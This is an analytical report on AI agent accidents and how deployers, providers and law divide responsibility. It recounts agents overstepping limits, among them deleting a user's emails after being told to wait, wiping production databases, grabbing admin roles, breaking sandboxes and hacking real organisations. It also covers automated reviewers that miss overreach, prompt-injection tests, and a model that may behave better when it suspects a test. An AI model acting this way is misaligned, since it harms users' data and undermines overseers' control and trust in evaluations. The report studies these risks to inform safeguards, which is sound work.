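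The same month, the open-source agent OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". When it began deleting anyway, she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

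Yue had tried the same workflow on a small test inbox for weeks. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the conversation to keep working, and she believes it lost her instruction when it did. She wasn't sure this was the whole explanation. She had deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but thought she might have missed one.

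The agent only needed to read Yue's email to do what she had asked. Access that didn't allow deletion would have protected the inbox even if the agent didn't follow her instruction. There is no sign that Yue removed such a limit. She relied on the same instruction while giving the agent something more valuable to work on, a form of relaxation that doesn't show up in settings files.

Yue said she "got overconfident" because the test had gone well, so trust was one reason she took more risk. She had first tried the agent where mistakes would do little harm, as a careful deployer should, but a small inbox couldn't test how the agent behaved in a long session. Her case looks more like a recalibration based on the wrong test than a response to a model that its provider had made safer.

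### Near misses inside Anthropic

Anthropic's incident log covers overreach by its employees' agents. One agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes these cases to the model being "overeager". In another example, an agent told to "cancel my job" tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

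Anthropic has also described three actions that its automated reviewer stopped:

- When an upload to an internal drive failed, an agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 containers and had queued deletions that would have torn down hundreds of GPUs running training jobs.
- Someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

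In the first two cases, the agent appears to have had far more access than it needed, and the reviewer was making up for the lack of a tighter limit. The third case is unclear because Anthropic doesn't say whether the agent's credentials would have let it assign an administrator role. Anthropic also doesn't say whether anyone had recently loosened these agents' access. The company has said that it now gives Claude access it would have refused a year earlier, so some of these near misses could be a result of growing trust, but nothing published connects them to that change.

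These examples aren't a fair sample either. Anthropic chose the three blocked actions for an article about making automated review the default. Its test set consists of 52 actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so it can't include overreach that nobody noticed.

A count of blocked actions would include false alarms as well as near misses. At the payroll company Gusto, the automated reviewer blocked something in about 10% of sessions, which Anthropic calls evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work". But in Anthropic's earlier test, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. Gusto's figure therefore doesn't show whether agents overreach often or hardly ever.

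Accidents also happen before a model reaches a deployer. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had left their test environments, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026).

### What case reports can establish

| Incident | What the agent could do | Missing control | Had someone removed it? | Was trust in the model the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost Explorer | Change a production system | A second person's approval | Unclear | Nobody says so |
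| PocketOS | Delete anything in the cloud account | A narrower token and a delay on deletion | No, neither had existed | The founder relied on the model, but didn't know what it could reach |
| DataTalks.Club | Destroy the whole course platform | The owner's own review of each plan | Yes | Yes, mainly trust in its competence |
| Yue's inbox | Delete email | Access without deletion | Apparently not, but she raised the stakes | Yes, after a successful trial |
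| Anthropic's near misses | Publish files, stop training jobs | Tighter limits on access | Unknown | Unknown |

The cases do show that a written instruction is no substitute for a limit on access. Both PocketOS and Yue had told their agents to ask first, and one such failure is enough to show this. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's production data. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without putting their code at risk (Fortune, 2025).

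Better models haven't ended these accidents. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, a newer model than the one at PocketOS, reportedly wiped a production database it had mistaken for a test one. According to Antipov's Russian-language report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026), backups saved only part of the data. The newer model may still make such mistakes much less often, and a single case can't show how often an instruction or a disposition fails.

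The cases are poor evidence of why deployers relax their safeguards. In only two did the person responsible cite trust, and both trusted the agent because it had seemed to do its job well. Nobody said that they had dropped a control because the provider had made the model more cautious. Someone may have done so without saying so, because people who explain an accident usually want to settle who was at fault. Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, while many people online blamed Crane. In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that the broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to "the human factor". Companies can also have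 legal and commercial reasons to prefer one account of an accident, and Crane had already contacted lawyers.

Grigorev and Yue are more believable because they had less to gain from their explanations. But almost anyone would say "I trusted it too much" after an agent had destroyed their data, and someone who delegated a task only to save time might say it too.

The press favours dramatic accidents that someone involved is willing to describe. It rarely covers a deleted database that the company restores from a backup in ten minutes, or a deletion that fails because the agent's token has narrow permissions. Reported cases therefore overrepresent deployers with weak controls, and they can't show how many others gave an agent the same access without coming to harm. Less visible failures, such as an agent copying private data to the wrong place, are probably missing too.

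Incident databases have the same problems because they rely heavily on the press. The AI Incident Database's entry on PocketOS, *Incident 1469*, links to three news articles, at least one of which draws on Crane's post. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* is partly AI-generated. It lists real estate as an affected industry, apparently because PocketOS serves "rental" companies, and reports "significant data loss" without mentioning that Railway recovered the data. OECD's entry on Grigorev, *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), attributes the deletion to "overreliance and insufficient safeguards". That is close to Grigorev's own account, so it shouldn't count as a separate assessment.

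The number of incidents is also hard to interpret without knowing how much people used agents. Chandler cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which counted 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI agent or chatbot took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. Suppose that agents cause 100 accidents in a million tasks one year, and 200 in three million the next. The count has doubled, but the rate has fallen by a third. Neither figure shows whether riskier use offset some of the gain from better training. It offset half the gain if training alone would have cut the rate by two thirds, but none of it if training alone would have cut the rate by one third.

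Even with a reliable rate, researchers would need to know what each agent could do and what its deployer had recently changed. The AI Incident Database's entry on PocketOS names the model, its developers, the deployer and the parties harmed. It doesn't record whether approval prompts were on, when anyone last changed the agent's permissions, or which model PocketOS had used before Claude Opus 4.6. An investigator could collect those details from a cooperative deployer in a few minutes, and they would help show whether people loosen their controls after a safer model comes out.

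## How to divide safety between the model and the systems around it

A deployer with a safer model has to decide which of its own controls it can do without, and can work out part of the answer with arithmetic. Suppose an agent attempts D dangerous actions and a check stops a share b of them, so that D × (1 − b) get through. If the provider makes the model s times safer, so that the agent attempts only D/s dangerous actions, and the deployer drops the check, all D/s get through. The two totals are equal when s = 1/(1 − b), in which case dropping the check offsets the whole safety gain.

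In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and the automated reviewer stopped 89%. A deployer whose staff do no better than the testers can stop requiring staff approval without adding risk if the new model is at least 1.16 times as safe as the old one. To drop the automated reviewer without adding risk, the deployer would need a model about nine times as safe as the old one.

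The table follows an agent that takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and then gets a new model that is five times safer.

| | Dangerous attempts, all of which succeed with no check | Get past human approval | Get past automated review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, 10,000 actions | 10 | 8.6 | 1.1 |
| New model, 10,000 actions | 2 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| New model, 50,000 actions | 10 | 8.6 | 1.1 |

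If nothing else changes, the deployer loses very little by dropping human approval. The number of dangerous actions that get through still falls from 8.6 to 2, and keeping the approvals would have prevented only another 0.3. For a deployer that drops the automated reviewer, the number rises from 1.1 to 2, so it has more accidents despite using a safer model.

In the last row the agent takes five times as many actions, which is plausible once nobody has to approve them. Without a check, 10 dangerous actions get through, more than when people were approving the old model's actions. In general, a deployer that drops a check and multiplies the agent's actions by n needs a model n/(1 − b) times as safe. That is 5.8 times as safe if it drops human approval and 45 times if it drops the reviewer. The agent has presumably done five times as much useful work, so a deployer that used to rely on human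 approval still suffers much less damage per task, though its customers may care more about total damage.

These calculations treat every dangerous action as equally harmful. If the deployer also widens the agent's access, each accident could do more harm. With 10,000 actions and no approvals, the deployer is worse off than before once the average accident does 4.3 times as much harm.

They also assume that the new model's errors are as easy to catch as the old one's. Suppose training removes only mistakes the reviewer would have caught. The reviewer stopped 8.9 of the old model's 10 dangerous actions and missed 1.1. The new model attempts only 2, but they include the same 1.1. A deployer that keeps the reviewer then gets no benefit from the safer model, and one that drops it is worse off than before. It's therefore useful to know which errors a new model has stopped making, not just how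 many.

### What to leave to the model

Most rules cover only the dangers that someone thought of. PocketOS, for example, had a rule against destructive git commands, but its agent deleted a storage volume. A sandbox stops anything that crosses its boundary, foreseen or not, but doesn't limit what the agent does inside. A model that stops to ask when something looks wrong can help both with dangers the rules missed and with harmful actions inside the sandbox.

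*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Fo, a personal assistant that sends email and buys things for its users. The researchers work for Wajo, the company behind Fo. Fo has guardrails that hold certain messages until the user agrees, but none covers accepting a meeting in an email thread that the user has handed over. Fo accepted such meetings as readily with the guardrails on as with them off.

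The best evidence for relying on training comes from tests of prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each against several coding agents. With permission checks bypassed and no reviewer, 0.09% of attacks (about 2 in 2,160) succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automated review. In this test, a deployer would have gained more by choosing a resistant model than by adding a reviewer to a less resistant one.

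Anthropic paid for the test, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before the results came out. The attacks also didn't adapt to each model's responses, and Opus 4.7 did much worse against attacks that did. Still, so few of the test's attacks would have succeeded without the reviewer that it added almost no protection against them. A deployer worried only about this kind of prompt injection could reasonably argue for dropping the reviewer.

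That case wouldn't extend to other dangers, because training doesn't improve every disposition at once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But when Anthropic tested the model as an agent, without the safeguards added in production, it had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests among the models compared. The value of s therefore depends on how much the new model improved on the specific problem a check was catching. A deployer that keeps a reviewer mainly to stop overreach learns little from an injection score.

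### What to leave to infrastructure

The factorial experiment in *The Missing Boundary* helps separate the effect of telling an agent its limits from the effect of enforcing them. The agent could always complete its task by an approved route. In half the runs, the environment also offered an action that the operator had forbidden, such as deleting messages while sorting a mailbox. Separately, in half the runs, the software around the agent replaced its history with a summary that left out the prohibitions, though they still applied.

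When the forbidden action was available, agents took it in 9.3% of runs with the prohibitions in view and 55% with them missing. They never took it when it wasn't available. Adding pressure, such as a deadline, made much less difference, raising the rate from 49% to 61% when the prohibitions were missing and the action was available.

The experimenters then tested ten new kinds of work, with the forbidden action always available and the agent always under pressure. Agents took the action in 62% of 250 runs when the summary omitted the prohibitions and in none of 250 when they could see the original instructions. In four of these settings, the experimenters also tried a summary that kept the prohibitions, and agents took the forbidden action in none of 100 runs, compared with 87% when the summary omitted them. Shortening the history was therefore harmless in these tests as long as the summary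 kept the prohibitions. Summer Yue suspected that her agent deleted her email because a summary had omitted her instructions in the same way.

A violation does the deployer the same damage even if the agent never saw the instruction and so couldn't have disobeyed it. A cautious agent would check before taking a drastic step that nobody had mentioned, and some models checked far more often than others. When the prohibitions were missing, the share of runs that ended in a violation ranged from 30% for the best of the five models to 92% for the worst. A model's dispositions therefore matter a great deal once the instructions have failed. None of the five was a Claude model, so the rates may not carry over to the agents in the usage records.

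Some of the zeros are also more reassuring than others. Removing the action works whatever the model does. Keeping the prohibitions in view worked in all 250 runs of one experiment but failed in 28 of 300 runs of the other, so it reduces the danger but doesn't put a limit on it. It takes little effort, though, and a deployer can combine it with removing the action.

Olieslagers and colleagues compared a bare model with the full system around it on the same errands. The errands included traps, such as a user who muses about contacting someone without asking the assistant to do so. Each trap had a matched version in which acting was right, so an assistant couldn't score well by refusing everything. Three models given only basic instructions avoided all violations in 59% to 75% of trap runs. With the same tools, Wajo's system reached 88% without its guardrails and 94% with them.

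With the guardrails in place, the assistant was no more cautious and still decided to send much the same unrequested emails, but the guardrail held them and the user could say no. The guardrails also had drawbacks. On the matched versions, the full system went ahead in 91% of runs, compared with 94% to 95% for the bare models, and it asked the user more questions. The privacy guardrail removed something the user had wanted to share in most of the messages it changed. Wajo designed both the product and the test, so the size of the improvement needs outside confirmation. The finding that the guardrails worked without changing what the assistant tried to do is more believable, because it comes from reading the transcripts and isn't especially flattering to Fo.

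### A model that escapes less and suspects more

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. On this measure alone, Mythos 5.2 seems safe enough to justify dropping almost any check. It improved 12.6-fold on Mythos 5 in a few months, more than the ninefold improvement needed to drop a reviewer that catches 89% of dangerous actions.

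The difficulty is that Mythos 5.2 often treats its situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's investigators examined the model's internal activity during behavioural audits and judged that, in 43% of transcripts, it treated the situation as a test and this influenced a choice it made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

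As a rough calculation, suppose Mythos 5.2 behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and that it suspected one in 43% of the sandbox scenarios. All its violations would then come from the other 57%, at a rate of 5.4%, and the improvement over Mythos 5 would shrink to about 7 times, which is no longer enough to drop the reviewer. If it suspected a test in 90% of scenarios, the rate in the rest would be 31%, and most of the improvement would disappear. This calculation is unfavorable to Mythos 5.2 because it assumes that Mythos 5 never suspected a test. But nobody outside Anthropic can currently say which figure is closest.

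The problem extends beyond one company. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testing before release can miss dangerous capabilities. A sandbox avoids this weakness because it blocks the same connections whether or not the agent detects a test.

A sandbox protects only if it is set up correctly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and it was connected. Both the sandbox and the model's own restraint failed. The false statement about the sandbox may have weakened that restraint, because an agent that believes its targets are imaginary has less reason to hold back. Deployers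 should be careful about telling an agent that it is safely contained.

Monitoring caught these incidents late. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of them. The fourth happened in January 2026 but came to light only in August, when staff were collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator. Logs can help a deployer learn from an accident, but they are a poor substitute for a control that acts before one happens.

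The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a security exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic had disabled the cyber safeguards it applies to its general releases, so the rate isn't a guide to ordinary use. Still, the harm would have been much less likely if the model had shown more restraint or had not had internet access.

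Anthropic doesn't rely on the model's disposition alone either. It sells the same model in two forms, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The company's *Risk Report* (2026) argues both that its models are unlikely to be badly misaligned and that its controls would probably limit the harm if they were. It calls the most serious harms from Anthropic's internal use "likely to be mitigated" but those from customers' use only "somewhat likely" to be, although it considers the harms from customers' use less likely to arise. Anthropic knows how its own agents are monitored but can only guess what monitoring its customers have kept.

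### Is automated review a relaxation?

Automated review is a useful test case because a deployer that adopts it replaces one check with another. Anthropic's reviewer has two stages. A fast filter decides whether to block each risky action, and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, a slower stage reasons about the case and can overrule the filter. Both stages see the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so its explanations can't sway the decision. The reviewer also did better in tests without them.

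| Anthropic's tests in March 2026 | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreach missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 invented attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage is meant to spare users interruptions. It reduces false alarms to about a twentieth but lets through 2.6 times as much overreach. A tired developer who switches off prompts also trades safety for fewer interruptions, but Anthropic made that trade once, after measuring both effects.

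Anthropic's choice is understandable. In the example with 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, the fast filter alone would stop about 9 dangerous actions and block about 850 harmless ones, which few developers would tolerate. With both stages, the reviewer stops about 8 dangerous actions and blocks 40 harmless ones, so one block in six is justified. If the model were five times safer, the reviewer would stop fewer than 2 dangerous actions and still block 40 harmless ones, so only about one block in 25 would be justified. The reviewer would be just as accurate, but to its users it would seem to do little except block harmless actions. A safer model can therefore make a good check look useless, which may tempt deployers to drop it even if they don't want to take more risk.

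The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. A deployer that wanted to drop this reviewer would therefore need a model somewhere between 3 and 11 times as safe.

Whether switching to automated review relaxes safeguards depends on what the deployer was doing before. For someone who had bypassed all the checks, automated review is a new safeguard that stops about 83% of overreach. For someone who approved nearly everything, as Anthropic's testers did, it replaces a weak check with a strong one. It relaxes safeguards for someone who would have caught more than 83% of the overreach. Such people are probably rare, since the best catch rate in the approval experiments was 76%, with prompts that took half a minute each to answer.

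Adopting the reviewer could still lead to compensation, because people can leave the agent running for hours. Going by the experiment with paid testers, a deployer that replaced human approval with the reviewer could let the agent take nearly eight times as many actions before more dangerous actions got through than under human approval. Business customers' code changes rose by only 25%, so the switch looks worthwhile for most of them. The calculation changes if they also connect the agent to systems they would previously have kept away from it.

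My own division of labour would be wrong if the layers shared their mistakes, and here they partly do.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. An agent that overreaches has usually made the same mistake. The reviewer and the agent are also both Claude models, so they may well share blind spots, and multiplying their failure rates would underestimate how often both fail together.

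Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer. Apollo Research, a UK safety company, spent two weeks inserting invented attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more information about the project it was protecting. Apollo then tried attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new reviewer caught about half of the attacks the earlier version missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this isn't the miss rate on real work, and it hasn't published a new figure for ordinary overreach to compare with the 17%.

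### Controls that are hard to relax

The strictest control is not always the best choice, because a control protects a deployer only while it is on. If a sandbox stops every dangerous action of some kind but people switch it off for half of their work, it stops half of those actions, fewer than a reviewer that stays on and catches 83%. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and network access breaks the isolation.

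Users commonly relax safeguards by writing rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one that exempts every Python command. Claude Code suspends these rules when a user enters auto mode, even if the user has forgotten them, and keeps narrower ones in force. However, Anthropic says its list of dangerous rules is incomplete, and the suspended rules return as soon as the user switches to another mode. Deleting them, or making them expire when the model changes, would be safer but more annoying for users.

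Some actions are off limits even if the user asks for them. Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside address, and companies can add their own prohibitions. A user who insists has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. With a fixed ban, users aren't asked to approve an action just after the agent has given a plausible reason for it, which is when the people in Yan's experiment gave in. Bans work best for types of actions that users almost never need, because a broader ban, such as one on all deletion, would soon drive people out of auto mode.

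Narrow credentials work without relying on anyone's judgement when the agent acts. A read-only database key prevents every deletion, including those a reviewer would have missed, even when the agent takes five times as many actions. It also limits how far the deployer can push the agent, and in Trammell's example a limit cut the offset from nearly 180% to about half. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* calls permissions and separate environments the first line of defence and leaves human supervision to deal with what they don't cover. Someone can still remove this protection by issuing a broader key, so it helps if the person with that authority isn't the one rushing to get the work done.

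A deployer can drop approvals for actions that can be undone without losing much. Auto mode doesn't review edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and undo them later. When a command might discard unsaved work, the reviewer now gets a list of what it would destroy. Nobody can undo a sent email, so Wajo's approach of holding the message makes more sense for email, despite the extra questions.

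### Widening permissions on evidence

Deployers often widen an agent's access because it has done well so far. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes what can happen as a result. The paper reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its situation. The outside reviewers looked for routes to severe harm that didn't need those abilities.

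In one scenario described by Barrett and colleagues, a team starts by giving the model low-risk work such as writing tests. The model builds up a good record, so the team gives it more autonomy and checks it less. Eventually it writes most of the new software, and nobody understands the result well enough to notice when something has gone wrong. This can happen even if the model is well aligned throughout. Barrett and colleagues call the scenario highly plausible without strong oversight, but they did not observe it at DeepMind. It also suggests that a deployer can't count on restoring a check later, because the people who would do the checking may have lost the knowledge they need.

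They also point out that ordinary errors can do enormous damage in systems with privileged access. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Good values in a model would have done little to prevent that. DeepMind's tests examined only the model, whereas Barrett and colleagues list 11 parts of a deployed system, including memory, access control, monitoring and the people who can intervene.

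Barrett and colleagues propose that deployers state in advance when the argument for safety would stop holding. A deployer would name the model version and the tasks the argument covers, and reassess after a model update, a jump in capability or a change in what the agent can access. It would also record near misses. DeepMind did set a time limit on its own case, which covered only immediate successors within four months, but Barrett and colleagues object that the limit wasn't tied to anything measurable.

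If dangerous attempts occur at a rate p per action, the chance of seeing none in n actions is about exp(−np), which falls to 5% when n = 3/p. The deployer whose old model made 10 dangerous attempts in 10,000 actions, and whose reviewer catches 89% of them, needs a new model with a rate of about 1.1 in 10,000 before it can drop the reviewer. During the trial, the deployer should leave the reviewer on and count the dangerous attempts it catches. Allowing for the attempts the reviewer misses, the deployer needs about 31,000 actions without a genuine catch, which would take two months at 500 actions a day. The reviewer would also block about 120 harmless actions in that time, and someone would have to confirm that they were harmless.

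A large company could record enough error-free actions to test a model for everyday mistakes. It couldn't do so for a disaster that happens once in a million actions, because the test would take three million actions without one, and the next model would arrive long before it finished. A good record can therefore justify requiring fewer approvals where errors are frequent and people can repair them, but it can hardly ever justify removing a limit on rare and irreversible errors.

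Permissions should also narrow again after errors. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* models the incident rate as a baseline plus a contribution from each past incident, with these contributions fading over time. In two sets of agent records, this model predicted later failures better than one that ignored past incidents. The analysis was exploratory, and one dataset had only 52 incidents in its held-out test sessions. In simulations, a policy that used the history to move control between a person and the agent did better than leaving either in charge throughout. The simulations assume that human checking makes further errors less likely, so they can't test whether it does.

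AISI followed roughly this course after its agents acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest security tests. Before resuming, it tightened internet access, began monitoring the tests as they ran and reassessed their design. By October it could restart most of the work, with the agents under closer control than before.

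## Who is responsible under law, contract and insurance

Either the provider or the deployer could prevent many agent accidents, and each has more reason to try if it pays for the damage. But if only one of them pays, the other has little reason to be careful.

Suppose an agent would do $100,000 of damage a year at one company if nobody took care. Better training would cost the provider $20,000, and tighter access would cost the deployer $20,000. Training alone would cut the damage to $64,000, tighter access alone to $50,000, and both together to $20,000. The total cost is lowest, at $60,000, when both take care.

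| Who pays for the damage | Who takes care | Damage plus cost of care |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | Provider only | $84,000 |
| The deployer | Deployer only | $70,000 |
| Each pays half | Deployer only | $70,000 |
| The provider if it skipped the training, otherwise the deployer | Both | $60,000 |

Splitting the cost of damage equally doesn't work because each company gets only half the benefit of its own care. If the deployer is already careful, training prevents another $30,000 of damage, but the provider saves only $15,000, which is less than the training costs. The rule in the last row works if a court can tell whether the provider trained the model well enough. The companies could also agree on the cheapest outcome by contract, but the deployer would need a way to check the training it was paying for.

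Legal scholars call the party that can prevent an accident most cheaply the least-cost avoider, a term associated with Guido Calabresi, and often argue that this party should pay for the accident. With AI agents, the least-cost avoider depends on the failure. The provider is usually better placed to prevent prompt injection, because one round of training protects every customer, while the deployer knows what a token is for and so is better placed to restrict it. Sometimes the least-cost avoider is a third company, such as Railway, which could have delayed the deletion at PocketOS.

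OpenAI's *Practices for governing agentic AI systems* describes an agent that makes a mistaken purchase from an airline. The deployer could have required approval, the user could have barred the agent from making purchases, and the airline could have asked for a person's consent. Each can therefore blame the others. Amazon similarly cited "user error" in response to reports about its coding agent.

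Insurance can also make people less careful, because someone else pays for the harm. Economists call this moral hazard. It differs from risk compensation, in which people take less care because something has become safer. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) measured moral hazard among American drivers from 1970 to 1998, when many states adopted no-fault laws. Under these laws, injured people claim from their own insurer and have less right to sue the driver who hit them. They estimated that the laws raised traffic deaths by about 6%, and that wider insurance coverage raised them too. The estimate is disputed, since other studies of no-fault laws have found no effect on deaths. Deployers could well respond more strongly to insurance than drivers do, because they mostly risk money, while drivers also risk their own safety.

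### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act gives duties to both providers and deployers, but its human oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. These duties usually don't cover an ordinary coding agent. The provider is whoever puts the system on the market under its own name, which may be a company that built a hiring tool on someone else's model.

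The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the rule on oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stop them. Providers can build safeguards in, specify safeguards for the deployer to apply, or do both. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must:

- follow the provider's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
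- monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk even when used as instructed
- report serious incidents, and keep the system's logs for at least six months

A lot therefore depends on the provider's instructions. If they require a person to confirm every rejected job application, a deployer that switches off this step breaks the rule. If they only call for "appropriate oversight", the deployer has much more freedom to relax its safeguards.

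Providers must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A provider that had recorded customers routinely bypassing a check would find it hard to argue that this was unforeseeable.

Article 14 mentions automation bias by name and requires providers to supply the system in a way that enables its overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely on it too much. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this uneven split of responsibility and argues that the focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The laboratory research also gives reason to doubt that awareness is enough, since neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. An overseer who knows about the bias but has 200 applications to confirm in a morning will probably still confirm them without checking each one carefully.

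These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU attributed the delay to late technical standards and unfinished national arrangements. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Widening an agent's permissions may not count as changing its design, so a deployer that relaxes safeguards only in this way might not bring an older system under the rules.

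A deployer can also become a provider under the Act, for example by turning a general-purpose system into a hiring tool. The original provider would normally have to help the deployer comply. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* describes an exception for original providers that have expressly said their system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Such a clause in the provider's terms can therefore leave the deployer with much more of the compliance work.

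### Liability for defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive could matter sooner. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it.

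Under the directive, if a defect in the model and a mistake by the deployer together harm a customer, the provider still owes the customer full compensation, though it may be able to recover some of the money from the deployer. A court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault, so someone who turned off the approval prompts on their own agent might receive less.

Courts will judge a product partly by how its manufacturer presents it. If a provider advertises a model as unusually cautious, people may be entitled to expect more safety from it, which would make a defect easier to show. This gives providers a reason not to exaggerate how cautious their models are.

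But only individuals can claim, and the directive doesn't cover data used for professional purposes. A person whose agent deleted family photographs might have a claim, but a company like PocketOS would have none for its customer database. Businesses suffered most of the damage in the reported incidents, and they have to rely on contracts and other national law.

### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

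The European Commission can already enforce the Act's separate rules for companies that supply general-purpose models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. As of 6 December 2026, it had not opened them. Bloomberg's sources expected a start in December but said the decision could slip to January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

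The European Commission's AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews reporting.

The Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during internal tests. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. Either way, the investigations may be of little help in deciding how to divide blame between companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their own models, so each was both provider and deployer.

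### Negligence in the United States

In California, people and companies are liable for harm they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to both providers and deployers.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case in which a defendant had successfully used the argument that the law now bars. It gives one example of a failed attempt. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a bereavement fare, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

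Business groups worried that the bill would prevent defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI had behaved. To address this, the final text lets defendants argue about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A deployer sued over a leak can't blame its AI agent, but it can argue that the provider trained the agent poorly. The provider can reply that the deployer gave the agent too much access.

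Foreseeability will probably be the harder dispute. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) warns that courts may struggle with it because autonomous systems can behave in ways neither developers nor deployers could foresee. The defence that an agent's behaviour was unforeseeable should weaken as incidents accumulate. After the PocketOS incident, a company would have trouble convincing a jury that nobody could have expected an agent to use a token it found in an unrelated file.

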